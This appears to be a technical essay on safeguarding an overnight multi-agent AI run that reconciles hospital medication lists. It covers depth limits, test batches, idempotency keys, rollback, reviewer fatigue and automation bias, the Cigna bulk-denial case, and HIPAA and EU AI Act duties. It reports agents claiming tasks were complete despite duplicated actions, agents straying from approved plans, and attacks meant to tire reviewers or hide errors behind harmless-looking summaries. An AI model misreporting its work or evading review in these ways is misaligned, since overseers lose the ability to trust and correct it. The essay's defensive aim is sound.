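Suppose each agent that can change live records has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. A depth-3 run with five sub-agents per agent has 156 agents, counting the parent. If all of them can change live records, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999<sup>156</sup>, or about 14%. At depth 4 it is 54%. If only one agent can change live records, the chance is 0.1% at any depth.

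Wang's model also covers runs with no depth limit. The key quantity is how many sub-agents, on average, each agent with the right to act passes it to. The table applies the model to agents that each start five sub-agents, with the same 0.1% chance of harm.

| Chance that a sub-agent gets the right to act | Average number per agent | Chance of at least one serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
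| 20% | 1 | About 5% |
| 40% | 2 | About 89% |

When the average is above one, the chain of agents with that right may never end, and making each agent safer barely helps. A depth limit removes this problem but doesn't by itself make a run safe, as the 54% figure shows. Shared errors would raise all these figures, which are calculated as if agents fail independently. Wang's results come from theory and synthetic studies, not from deployed agents.

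Wang also proposes a risk budget, from which software deducts an amount each time it approves an irreversible action. The budget is guaranteed to limit total risk only if each deduction is at least as large as the action's true risk, taking into account why the system selected it. A hospital is unlikely to have risk estimates this reliable for medication changes. It can still apply Wang's main idea by letting every sub-agent write drafts but only one approval program change live medication lists.

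### How many lists a fault reaches

Suppose a wrong rule takes effect at 2 a.m. Someone notices it after a detection delay, and the agents stop after a further stopping delay. Until then they keep working at their usual rate, so:

lists affected = processing rate × (detection delay + stopping delay)

If 30 agents run at once and each takes three minutes per list, they process 10 lists a minute. If a pharmacist notices the fault after 12 minutes and needs 5 more to stop every agent, the agents will have applied the faulty rule to 10 × 17 = 170 lists. They can't process more lists than are left in the batch, and the rule may spoil only some of those they process.

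The hospital can reduce the damage by running more slowly.

| Agents at once | Lists per minute | Time for 400 lists | Lists affected in 17 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 40 minutes | 170 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1 hour | 113 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2 hours | 57 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 34 |

With five hours until rounds, the hospital gains little from finishing in 40 minutes. Ten agents would finish in two hours and cut the number of affected lists by two-thirds.

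The stopping delay is often easier to shorten than the detection delay. Shutting down every agent may take minutes, but the record system can immediately reject any further changes from the run. If it does, the number of lists falls from 170 to about 120, even if some agents keep running.

### Test batches

The hospital can also run a few lists first, have a pharmacist check them against the charts, and hold the rest until they pass. If a share *p* of lists is wrong and the pharmacist checks *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

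1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When 5% of lists are wrong, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding one. But if a fault affects only 1% of patients, it escapes a sample of 59 about 55% of the time, because 0.99<sup>59</sup> is 0.553. (These figures assume a very large batch. With 400 lists, the results are slightly better, at 96% and 53%.)

| Lists checked | Smallest fault found with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 1% fault |
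| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% of lists | 90% |
| 20 | 14% of lists | 82% |
| 59 | 5% of lists | 55% |
| 299 | 1% of lists | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist recognises every error. If they miss one in five, the chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of lists by checking 59 of them falls from 95% to 91%. At ten minutes per list, checking 59 would take two pharmacists almost five hours, which is all the time before rounds. Checking 10 would take them 50 minutes and would probably catch a rule that causes errors in at least a quarter of the batch.

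Rare faults call for a stratified sample, which takes some lists from each group of patients whose lists might go wrong in a different way. Suppose four of the 400 patients are on dialysis and the brief contains a wrong rule about their drugs. A random sample would need 211 lists to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these patients. A stratified sample needs only one list from the dialysis group, provided the rule spoils every list in that group. If a fault spoils only half the lists in a group of 20, checking five of the 20 finds it 98% of the time.

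A pharmacist would probably choose groups such as children, intensive-care patients, people on insulin or blood thinners, and patients with handwritten charts. The method fails when a fault affects only a group nobody thought of, such as patients who changed wards during the outage, so a few random lists should stay in the sample. The sample should not be the first 10 names in the register, because they might all come from one ward.

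### Drafts and records that change

With staged writes, the 170 wrong lists are saved as drafts, which the hospital can delete before anyone acts on them. Several recent designs similarly treat an agent's work as a transaction that takes effect only if it passes its checks. If the work fails those checks, the system in *Agentic Transaction* (2026) reverses the intermediate changes or compensates for them.

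*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds changes until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This would help when two sub-agents handle the same patient. In the paper's tests, the method improved recovery from planted faults. It also stopped irreversible actions from taking effect too early, if the system had classified them correctly. A hospital that forgot to class "send to pharmacy" as irreversible would lose that protection for that action.

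Drafts can also go out of date. A sub-agent might read a chart at 2.10 a.m. and draft a dose change. If a doctor stops the drug at 3 a.m., a pharmacist could still approve the draft at 4 a.m. The system should compare the current chart with the version the sub-agent read. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a simple version check reacts to harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. If a nurse had only corrected the patient's phone number, the check would block a good draft. A better check would test whether the drug, the dose or anything else the draft relied on had changed.

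### Retries that do no harm

When a request times out, the sub-agent can't tell whether it was carried out. For example, a sub-agent may ask the record system to add a missed dose and get no reply. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the system may have saved the dose but the reply was lost. If the sub-agent checks the record and finds no dose, the request may be lost or just late. If it sends the request again and the first one then arrives, the record will show two doses.

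Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle requests that the test software lost, delayed or repeated. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in which agents sent emails, charged customers and updated databases through six simulated services. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was late and 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

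Better models can't fully solve the problem of late requests. Li proves that an agent that always finishes the job when its first request is lost will sometimes duplicate the action when the request is only late, because it can't tell the two cases apart before it retries. The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before retrying. Waiting 120 seconds gave 99% success when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, but waiting an hour gave only 84% when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

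The remedy is a unique request key, called an idempotency key. The agent's software attaches the key to a request and uses the same key for every retry. If the record system has already acted on that key, it returns the first result without acting again. When Li made keys available for every action, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key, and a few came from agents that changed the key when they retried. This suggests that software, rather than agents, should create the keys. Li ran this comparison after the preregistered part of the study and calls it exploratory, but the effect is large and has a simple mechanism.

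*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) builds the key from selected fields of the request and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. For a missed dose, the hospital could build the key from the run number, patient, drug and scheduled time. If the key left out the time, the system could treat an 8 p.m. dose as a repeat of the 8 a.m. one and discard it. If the key included the sub-agent's ID, a replacement sub-agent would generate a new key and could add the dose again. The system should also reject a repeated key that arrives with a different dose, and a person should review the conflict.

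Some of Li's other results affect how the hospital should set up its run:

- Automatic retries by ordinary client software, without keys, cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.
- Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so the night manager can't rely on their summaries.
- Removing a sentence that told agents to do everything exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve.
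- Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check the result (13%) than when they could check (about 30%), because without a check they usually asked a person.

### Automatic stops

A program can monitor the run for problems and stop it without waiting for a pharmacist to notice them. It can count drug lists that lose a drug without a chart entry to explain it, reports that fail a format check, and requests that the record system refuses, but it can't judge whether a dose is right.

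Suppose 2% of lists normally fail such checks, and the program stops the run if three or more fail in any block of 20. A fault that makes 30% of lists fail would stop the run in the first block 96% of the time. At 10 lists a minute, a block takes two minutes. If the run takes another minute to stop, the fault affects about 30 lists instead of 170.

The same rule misses smaller faults. If 10% of lists fail, each block has only about a one-in-three chance of triggering a stop. The rule also causes false alarms. A normal block has a 0.7% chance of triggering a stop, so a full run of 20 blocks has about a 13% chance. Requiring four failures would reduce false alarms but miss more real faults. The hospital would need to set the threshold from past runs, because an outage may raise the normal failure rate. The law requires some automatic limits in trading, but the thresholds used there don't carry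 over to medication lists.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

Rollback returns a record to its earlier state. The simplest method restores a copy of the whole database, but after an overnight run this would also erase everything nurses had entered since the copy was made. The hospital should instead save each list before the agents change it, and reverse their changes one by one. If a doctor has since edited the same list, a person has to decide what to keep.

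Some effects occur outside the record system. *Cordon* (2026) offers full rollback only for local data. It holds back outside effects until the transaction passes its checks, and once it has released them, the operator can only audit them or compensate for them.

| Effect | Can the hospital reverse it? | What remains to be done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A draft that nobody has approved | Yes | Delete it |
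| A change to a live list | Yes, in the record | Find out who read the list in the meantime |
| A message to an outside pharmacy | No | Send a correction and confirm that someone has read it |
| A drug that a nurse has given | No | Tell the doctor, and monitor or treat the patient |
| A missed dose | No | Ask the doctor whether to give it late |

A correction may also fail to restore what was lost. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if it is refunded, because the customer went without the money until the refund. The hospital mainly needs to know whether anyone acted on a list before it was corrected, so each list should show when the agents changed it and who opened it afterwards.

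### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The original document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers many of these limits:

- **Size and speed.** Operators should limit the resources agents use, for example with rate limits that interrupt long tasks. Agents should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.
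- **Stopping.** By default, agents should stop in uncertain situations and pass the problem to a person. Monitoring should be able to trigger alerts or pauses, and unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce an agent's permissions.
- **Containment.** Organisations should isolate agents so that a failure stays small, and require human approval for actions that have a high impact.
- **Gradual use.** Organisations should begin with limited access and expand it as evaluations allow. This applies to the introduction of a system over time, whereas a test batch protects a single night's run.
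- **Reversal.** Developers should be able to return the system to a version whose behaviour is known to be good. That would restore the agents but not the medication lists they had changed.

The agencies give no figures for depth, number of agents or error rates, and they report no measurements of how well the limits work. They acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still immature. Their advice is a reasonable checklist, but a hospital would have to choose its own numbers.

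They also recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the hospital's run, because medication lists are sensitive and mistakes in them can injure people. Restricting agents to drafts lowers the risk, but the task is still sensitive because the agents have to read patients' records.

### The cost of waiting in an emergency

Every limit takes time, and patients can come to harm while they wait for a correct list. With 30 agents, a test batch of 10 lists takes about three minutes, and two pharmacists then take 50 minutes to check it. The agents draft the other 390 lists in 39 minutes. They would finish in a little over an hour and a half, which leaves people more than three hours to review the drafts before rounds.

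Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Let *q* be the chance of a shared fault that spoils every list, *h* the harm from one wrong list, *D* the delay in hours and *c* the harm from leaving one list uncorrected for an hour. If the test always finds the fault, it does more good than harm when:

*qh* > *Dc*

The number of lists cancels out, because a larger batch increases both sides equally. With a 2% chance of a fault and a one-hour delay, the test is worthwhile if a wrong list does more harm than leaving a list uncorrected for 50 hours. An hour's wait does almost no harm to a patient who is asleep and has no drugs due until morning, but it could be dangerous for someone who needs insulin at 3 a.m.

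The hospital therefore shouldn't make all 400 patients wait for the same test. The pharmacists can first reconcile the lists of patients who need a high-risk drug within the next hour or two, while the agents prepare the test batch. Two pharmacists can do about 12 lists an hour by hand, so this works only if the urgent group is small. If it is large, the hospital has to add staff or accept a smaller test.

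Stopping the run is also safe only if staff have another way to work. Here the wards can keep using the paper charts they have used all night. The joint guidance recommends that agents keep some functions working when others fail, and a stop can likewise be partial. If the fault concerns deleted drugs, the record system can refuse deletions from every agent and still accept drafts that add missed doses.

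## Human approval when a batch outruns its reviewers

Drafts keep a wrong dose out of the live record only if the person approving them notices the mistake. Suppose a pharmacist needs ten minutes to reconcile a list from scratch and three to check a drafted list against the patient's charts. Checking all 400 drafts then takes 20 hours. One pharmacist with four hours before rounds has 36 seconds per list.

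The agents take about three minutes to draft each list, as long as a pharmacist takes to check one, so each agent keeps one pharmacist busy full time. Ten agents would finish all 400 drafts in two hours, but one pharmacist would have checked only 40 by then. Adding agents makes the queue grow faster but doesn't get the checking finished any sooner.

Spreading the four hours evenly over 400 lists is also a poor use of the time. If opening the right charts takes 20 seconds, the pharmacist has 16 seconds left for a comparison that needs 160, and can check only about a tenth of the entries on each list. Checking 80 lists completely would take the same four hours and cover a fifth of all entries. An "approve all" button makes the quick check appear more thorough than it was, because every list ends up with a pharmacist's name on it.

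### Why reviewers stop looking

People who must answer one permission request after another tend to stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Anthropic and Perplexity, which build agents, described it as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that clinicians may defer to several agents that agree with one another, which would leave oversight "procedural rather than substantive". Their review covers 21 articles, eight of them reviews themselves, so it is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how often clinicians do this.

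Experiments have measured a related tendency, automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

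Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from one group missing good advice rather than receiving bad advice.

Warnings can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital could put a similar light on every draft if the rating models don't work from the sub-agents' brief.

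The trial closest to the hospital's task had more mixed results. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues asked 30 US pharmacists to decide whether a photograph of a filled medicine bottle matched a reference image. Each pharmacist did this 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw how certain the AI was.

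| Situation | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises approving it | No separate figure | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises approving it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The percentages are the share of correct decisions. The second row, where the AI approves a wrong drug, matters most for patients but is the weakest evidence in the table. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each percentage is based on 30 decisions, and the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. The evidence on false alarms, in the last row, is stronger because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. These false alarms led pharmacists to reject drugs they would usually have accepted.

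An older study of 27 radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A pharmacist who has just approved 50 good drafts is in a similar position to those readers after their first ten mammograms.

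Attaching the sub-agent's reasoning to each draft may not solve this. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. So a pharmacist may trust an agent most about an illegible chart, where the agent is most likely to be wrong.

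In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with real patients from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's conclusions. The comparison measured only how similar the notes were, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a serious error.

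Errors were also far more common in the experiments than the hospital would expect. Lester and colleagues lowered their AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that each pharmacist would see enough mistakes. If 2% of the hospital's drafts are wrong, the pharmacist will see 49 correct drafts for each wrong one. None of these trials shows how well people stay alert at that rate.

### Cigna's bulk denials

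Doctors were signing off decisions in bulk long before AI agents existed. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PXDX, a system the US health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Its algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses, and marked mismatches for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials. Former employees said the doctors signed them in batches, without opening the patients' files.

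Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't prevent anyone from getting care because they took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but he also said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

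A single entry on the PXDX list could affect thousands of patients, much as one rule in a parent agent's brief can affect a whole batch. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test. If the entry was wrong for some patients, a doctor who signed the denials without opening their files could not have known.

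Appeals could correct few of the mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, patients would have left 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

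Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) they filed with the company, they alleged that Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a federal judge in California let legal claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed at the end of March 2025, citing Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge also dismissed the legal claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported.

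Only two of the six named plaintiffs remained after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). That request concerns who may sue together, and the court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

Unlike Cigna, which saved money whenever a denial stood, a hospital gains nothing from a wrong medication list. Its night pharmacist would have better motives than an insurer's claims department, but would still have less time to check each list as the batch grew.

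### Four ways to approve a batch

The hospital can have its pharmacist glance at every list, check a random sample, check only flagged lists, or approve the plan before the run. The table assumes that the pharmacist has four hours, that 8 of the 400 lists each contain one wrong entry, and that the pharmacist recognises every error in the entries they check.

| Scheme | Time needed | Separate errors caught, out of 8 | Would it catch a wrong rule in the brief? |
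| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every list, 36 seconds each | 4 hours | 0.8 on average | Probably, if the rule affects many lists |
| 80 lists at random, in full | 4 hours | 1.6 on average | Probably, unless it affects few patients |
| 80 flagged lists, in full | 4 hours | From 0 to 8, depending on the flags | Only if the flags respond to it |
| The plan, before the run | About 15 minutes | 0 | Yes, if the pharmacist sees that the rule is wrong |

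A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many lists are wrong but corrects only the ones it contains. Flags can do much better. If *E* lists are wrong, the flags pick out a share *s* of them, and the pharmacist recognises a share *d* of the errors on flagged lists, the number of wrong lists left is:

*E*(1 − *sd*)

If 8 lists are wrong, 60% of them are flagged, and the pharmacist recognises 80% of the errors in the flagged lists, about four wrong lists remain. If the flags are unrelated to the errors, as in a random selection, flagging 80 of the 400 lists covers only a fifth of the wrong ones.

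If sub-agents set the flags, the lists that never reach the pharmacist can include the errors that the agents were least able to detect. A sub-agent can flag a dose that it had trouble reading, but it has no reason to flag anything if it confidently reads 50 mg where the nurse wrote 5 mg, or follows a wrong rule exactly. Agents in Li's experiments likewise usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action.

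Ordinary software can flag some cases without relying on the agent's judgement. It could send the pharmacist every list on which a drug has been removed, a dose has more than doubled, or insulin or a blood thinner has changed. Reid and colleagues recommend that people review actions that are irreversible, novel or likely to have a high impact, and that automated rules handle reversible, low-risk ones. They also recommend human review when the system has low confidence, but this relies on the agent's judgement if the agent supplies the confidence score.

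It is safer for the pharmacist's screen to show the old entry, the new entry and the scanned chart, all taken directly from the record system, than to rely on an agent's summary. The Singapore Consensus describes research at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Even an honest summary can mislead if the agent that wrote it misread the chart.

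Approving the plan can protect the most patients per minute of review. A pharmacist who reads the brief may spot a wrong rule before any sub-agent applies it. Reid and colleagues suggest plan approval as one way to authorise agents whose possible actions nobody can list in advance, though they treat it as an open question. However, an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The hospital can reduce the risk of agents departing from the plan by having software copy the approved brief word for word to every sub-agent, and by granting only the permissions the plan requires.

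Combining the schemes makes better use of the four hours than any one alone. The pharmacist could spend 15 minutes on the brief before the run and then check 75 lists, 55 of them flagged and 20 chosen at random from the rest. One night's 20 random lists are too few to show that the flags work, but 15 runs would give 300, enough to reveal a fault that the flags miss in about 1% of cases.

That leaves 325 draft lists that nobody has read, and they should stay drafts until doctors can check them during rounds. If 20 wards share the work, each has about 16 lists, or 49 minutes of checking for one doctor. A plausible draft can mislead the doctors as easily as the pharmacist, but the doctors can ask many of the patients what they take.

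### Testing the reviewers

If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agents are in practice acting alone, regardless of the hospital's policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects nothing may have received excellent proposals or may not have read them.

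The hospital can measure how many errors the pharmacist catches by inserting drafts it knows to be wrong. Software keeps these drafts out of live records even if the pharmacist approves them. If the pharmacist catches six out of ten, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the hospital would need to pool results from several sessions. Checking ten planted drafts also takes half an hour, which is too much to ask on the night of an outage, so it would be better to run the test during a drill with a realistic workload.

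Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference estimates how much reviewers miss because of their workload. They also advise leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skill they need to judge the agents' work. In the hospital, pharmacists could keep reconciling a few lists from scratch on ordinary nights.

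### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the main European rule on human oversight, requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

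These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the revised start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one is for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The hospital's agents would probably fall under the later date if regulators class them as a medical device.

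US rules are more specific about who must decide, but they concern insurers' decisions on coverage, so they wouldn't govern the hospital's medication lists.

| Rule | What the human must do | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make any denial based on medical necessity | Since January 2025 |
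| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review such a denial before the insurer issues it | Expertise requirement since January 2024 |
| Federal claims rules for employers' health plans | On appeal, the plan must consult a qualified professional who was not consulted on the first denial | Since the early 2000s |

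Neither these rules nor the two EU articles set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must separately verify most matches before anyone acts on them. US rules do set deadlines for coverage decisions, but these limit only how long a review may take.

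SB 1120 bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary, and requires decisions to account for each patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is still a licensed physician, so the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether the doctor had really considered each patient. The law generally doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

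Regulators can challenge very fast reviews under more general standards. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" a computer's output would struggle to comply. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a few seconds would be enough, though this was an opinion and not a ruling.

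A hospital therefore has to set its own limit. Reid and colleagues recommend fixing a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to review each list, the limit is 20 lists an hour, without allowing for breaks. Software could enforce this limit by refusing to start new lists whenever more than an hour's worth of drafts is waiting.

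## Health-care rules on access, emergencies and records

US federal rules also govern who may open the 400 charts and what the hospital must record. Most of these rules come from HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which binds hospitals, insurers and the outside companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA lets a hospital give software access to records, so it doesn't forbid the overnight run. But it fits the run poorly, because it doesn't settle how to identify 20 short-lived copies of one program, and it requires emergency access to records without limiting how many patients' records that access can expose.

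### Duties under the Security Rule

The most relevant duties are in 45 CFR 164.312, the part of HIPAA's Security Rule that covers technical safeguards. The table summarises *Technical safeguards* as it appeared in July 2026 on eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

| Duty | What the hospital must do | In the overnight run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | Admit only people or software programs that have access rights | Grant rights to the agents explicitly |
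| Unique user identification | Give each user a unique name or number | Decide whether each sub-agent is a user |
| Emergency access procedure | Have a way to obtain necessary records in an emergency | Decide whether agents may use it |
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity | Log what each sub-agent opens and drafts, and check the log |
| Integrity | Protect records from improper changes or destruction | Keep drafts apart from the live lists |
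| Authentication | Verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be | Stop an agent from passing as a pharmacist |

The audit duty covers examining activity as well as recording it. If a sub-agent opens three documents and saves one draft for each patient, the run adds 1,600 entries to the log. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each entry would need almost four and a half hours. Software can do most of this work because the hospital knows in advance which 20 patients' records each sub-agent should open. Any entry for another patient is a violation, though this check would not detect a wrong dose.

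HIPAA also lists automatic logoff after a period of inactivity. The measure is "addressable", so a hospital that finds it unreasonable may document why and use an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable. Logoff protects an unattended terminal but does little to stop a runaway sub-agent, which is never idle. The expiry time on each grant is more useful for that.

### Whose identity the sub-agents should carry

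The access standard refers to "persons or software programs", but the identification duty refers only to users. A hospital could read that duty as covering 20 sub-agents, one agent program, or only the pharmacist who approved the run.

Using the duty pharmacist's login would be the worst choice. The log would show one pharmacist opening 400 charts in about an hour, often 20 at once, which looks like snooping. If the hospital learned to ignore that pattern, it could miss a pharmacist who really was snooping. Sharing the login is also hard to reconcile with the authentication duty, because a program would be logged in as a person.

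Under the safest reading of HIPAA, each sub-agent should have its own ID, because a shared service account would hide which sub-agent made a change. Each ID should also be linked to the duty pharmacist, which token exchange allows. Software can issue the IDs automatically, so issuing 20 takes hardly more effort than issuing one.

The log should also record what the pharmacist's screen showed at the moment of approval. Studies of people working with AI, described in Xie and colleagues' review of ethical issues, found that humans tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got the credit for successes. A log that contains only the pharmacist's name would make this imbalance worse.

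### How much of a record an agent may see

HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which is separate from the Security Rule, generally requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to limit its use of health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the treatment exception covers only disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by one. For example, this limit doesn't apply when another hospital asks for a patient's chart to treat them.

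The exceptions do not cover a hospital's use of its own records, even for treatment. The hospital needs a policy identifying which staff need access, to what kinds of information and on what conditions. The policy may let doctors and nurses open a patient's entire record, but the hospital has to state this explicitly in the policy and justify it. The hospital does not have to review each use separately.

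The hospital doesn't normally need each patient's authorisation for the run, because eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* lists treatment among the permitted uses. It does need an access policy suited to the agents. A reasonable one would let them see medication lists, current orders and scanned paper charts, but not billing records or old psychiatric notes.

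HIPAA may not strictly require the hospital to limit each sub-agent to the records of its own 20 patients. The standard requires reasonable steps, and HHS gives hospitals some flexibility in designing their policies. But limiting access this way takes little effort, so a hospital would struggle to justify giving every sub-agent the records of all 400 patients.

If the model runs on an outside AI company's computers, the hospital discloses patient information to that company with every brief. The company is not a health care provider, so the exception for disclosures to providers doesn't cover it. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces text that also applies the standard to business associates, HIPAA's term for such contractors. Forks could therefore be a problem, because each one would send the company another copy of everything the staff had told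 the parent.

### The delayed revision

HHS's proposed rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would deal with software more directly. It defines a user as a person and puts software in a separate category, "technology asset". Every user and asset would need a unique identifier, and the hospital would keep an inventory showing each asset's version and the person accountable for it.

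Several other proposals would affect the overnight run:

- Software would have to record all activity in real time, including reading and copying, and alert staff to signs of unauthorised activity.
- Users would need a separate identity for administrative work and other increased privileges.
- Emergency access would need technical procedures as well as written ones, and the hospital would have to test them at least once a year.

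The proposal still doesn't specify whether each running copy of an agent counts as an asset. A hospital might satisfy the inventory rule by registering "medication agent, version 3" once, without giving the 20 copies separate IDs.

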